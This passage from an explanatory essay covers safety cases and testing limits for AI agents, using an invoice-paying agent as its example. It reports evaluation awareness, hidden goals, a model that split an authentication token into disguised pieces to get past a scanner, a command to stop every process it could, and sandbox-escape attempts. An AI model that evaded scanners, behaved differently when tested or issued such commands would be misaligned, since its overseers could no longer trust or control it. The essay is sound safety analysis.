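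Donnelly and colleagues tried to settle this by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then checked three kinds of detection method against the sign, using the model's activations from before it appeared, and found none reliable. The experiment shows less about agents, because the sign seems to track exam-style questions. It appeared in almost every answer to MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but in none of the runs on AgentHarm, a safety benchmark for agents. Even when the system prompt stated that the session was an evaluation, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of AgentHarm runs.

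A practical alternative is to compare the test with real use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for the language model Beam. Except in the jailbreak tests, Beam mentioned being tested about as often in the report's safety evaluations as on deployment prompts. The report warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the environment. An invoice with an urgent change of bank account may look like a test even in real use, so the suspicion it raises wouldn't necessarily bias the result. A bank called "dummy_bank" exists only in the benchmark, so testers should remove clues like this one and keep the suspicious invoices.

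### Failure rates too low to test

Suppose the company would accept one payment to a thief in ten years. At 5,000 invoices a month, that is one in 600,000 invoices. Since the upper bound after n clean scenarios is about 3/n, the company would need 1.8 million independent invoices without a violation, which is 30 years of its own traffic. For any target, to show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in a given period, a team has to observe about three such periods without a failure.

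Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued in 1993 that testing alone can't establish extremely low failure rates in software. If a flight-control program may fail only once in a billion hours, the calculation above requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines in parallel would still need about 340 years. An agent's model may not stay the same for even one year, and strictly speaking, every new version restarts the count of failure-free hours.

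A Bayesian calculation gives a similar picture. If all failure rates seem equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for a time t without failing has a chance of

t / (t + s)

of running for a further time s without failing. After one clean year, the chance is 50% for another clean year and 9% for ten more. That starting assumption is too pessimistic for a payment rule of a few lines, but it takes evidence other than clean runs to justify a better one.

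A formal proof can provide some of that evidence, because it covers inputs that nobody has tested. Ray works out which policies a gate can enforce by checking each action before it happens. Such a gate can keep an agent under a daily payment limit by refusing any payment that would exceed it. The gate can't ensure that a confirmation follows every payment, because the money has already gone by the time the confirmation fails to appear. For the invoice agent, a gate could guarantee that no money goes to an unlisted account, but not that every supplier gets paid.

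Such a proof assumes that every payment goes through the gate and that the list contains no fraudulent accounts. Some policies also depend on judgements that code can't make reliably, such as whether an email contains personal data. Ray therefore says that "certified" in his paper does not mean "universal semantic safety".

Monitoring adds a second chance to stop a wrong payment. If a person or program caught nine in ten wrong payments before the bank sent the money, losses would be a tenth as frequent, provided that the payments that get past the rule are no harder to catch than others. A monitor that used the same approved list as the rule would miss the same fraudulent account.

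A staged release limits the damage while the company gathers evidence. The company could first let the agent pay only invoices under $500. After 300 independent payments without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%, so the expected loss would be at most about $5 per payment. The bound wouldn't apply to large invoices, which are more attractive to thieves. OpenAI limited and monitored the use of its long-running model, which let it find the problems, pause access and add safeguards before restoring access, but by then the model had posted to a public site.

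To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. One miss was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. It had no effect only because it timed out, so the "low-severity" rating understates the harm a similar command could do.

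### What one failure can refute

A single payment to a thief disproves the claim that the agent never pays unapproved accounts, so a hard gate can fail an agent on one run. Passing 200 runs, or any other number, can't certify the agent, because the claim also covers invoices that nobody has tested.

OpenAI describes a scanner that blocked an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in the text. The scanner may well have worked as specified, but this one run refuted the claim that it stopped the model from using tokens it shouldn't have, and thousands of earlier runs with unbroken tokens wouldn't have changed that.

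Claims about rates are harder to refute. An agent that violates the gate in 1% of scenarios has a 33% chance of at least one violation in 40 scenarios, so a single violation is compatible with a claim that the rate is "at most 1%". A single violation also doesn't show how common the problem is or which part of the system caused it.

The testers also have to confirm that the failure was real. The scorer might have misread an account number, or the harness might have loaded the wrong approved list. The agent might also have detected the simulation and paid the attacker because it treated the payment as having no consequences. If the trace shows a real payment call to an unapproved account, with the same rule and tools that the company uses, anyone who thinks it couldn't happen in deployment has to show why.

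### Benchmark results in safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A benchmark result can support one step of that argument, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and show that the test fits the context. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how developers could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for that argument, because a system with hidden goals would have a reason to behave well when it can tell it is being tested.

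*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) builds an example safety case for an AI system that helps people score bids for contracts. There is no agreed correct score, so the case compares pairs of one AI and one human reviewer with pairs of human reviewers on 200 synthetic bids. The difference was 2.8%, within a tolerance of 5%. This supports the claim that adding the AI changes agreement between reviewers very little on these bids. It doesn't show that the scores are right, since the AI and the people could share a bias. Extending the result to real bids also requires evidence that the synthetic bids resemble them.

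OpenAI has begun to use safety cases inside the company. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. OpenAI also asks developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work. A model like Opus 4.6, which seldom mentioned being tested but often recognised a test when asked, would easily stay below a threshold based only on what models mention.

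*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI wants people to challenge these documents. A second team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. This is a weaker check than an outside review because the dissenter still works for the company, though the guidelines also give auditors access to verify the case.

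By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. The reviews consider models and safeguards together, and the evidence for containment includes attempts by teams of OpenAI's strongest models to escape the sandbox. A successful escape reveals a hole to fix, but a failed attempt supports only a limited claim about those attackers.

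Government bodies are still working out what good practice would be. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now appear during development, before release. The institute plans to work with companies on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements.

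One of OpenAI's guidelines is to pause all affected training runs if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new vulnerability. The invoice company could similarly suspend automatic payments whenever someone changes the agent's model, tools or permissions, and restore them only after checking which parts of its argument still hold.
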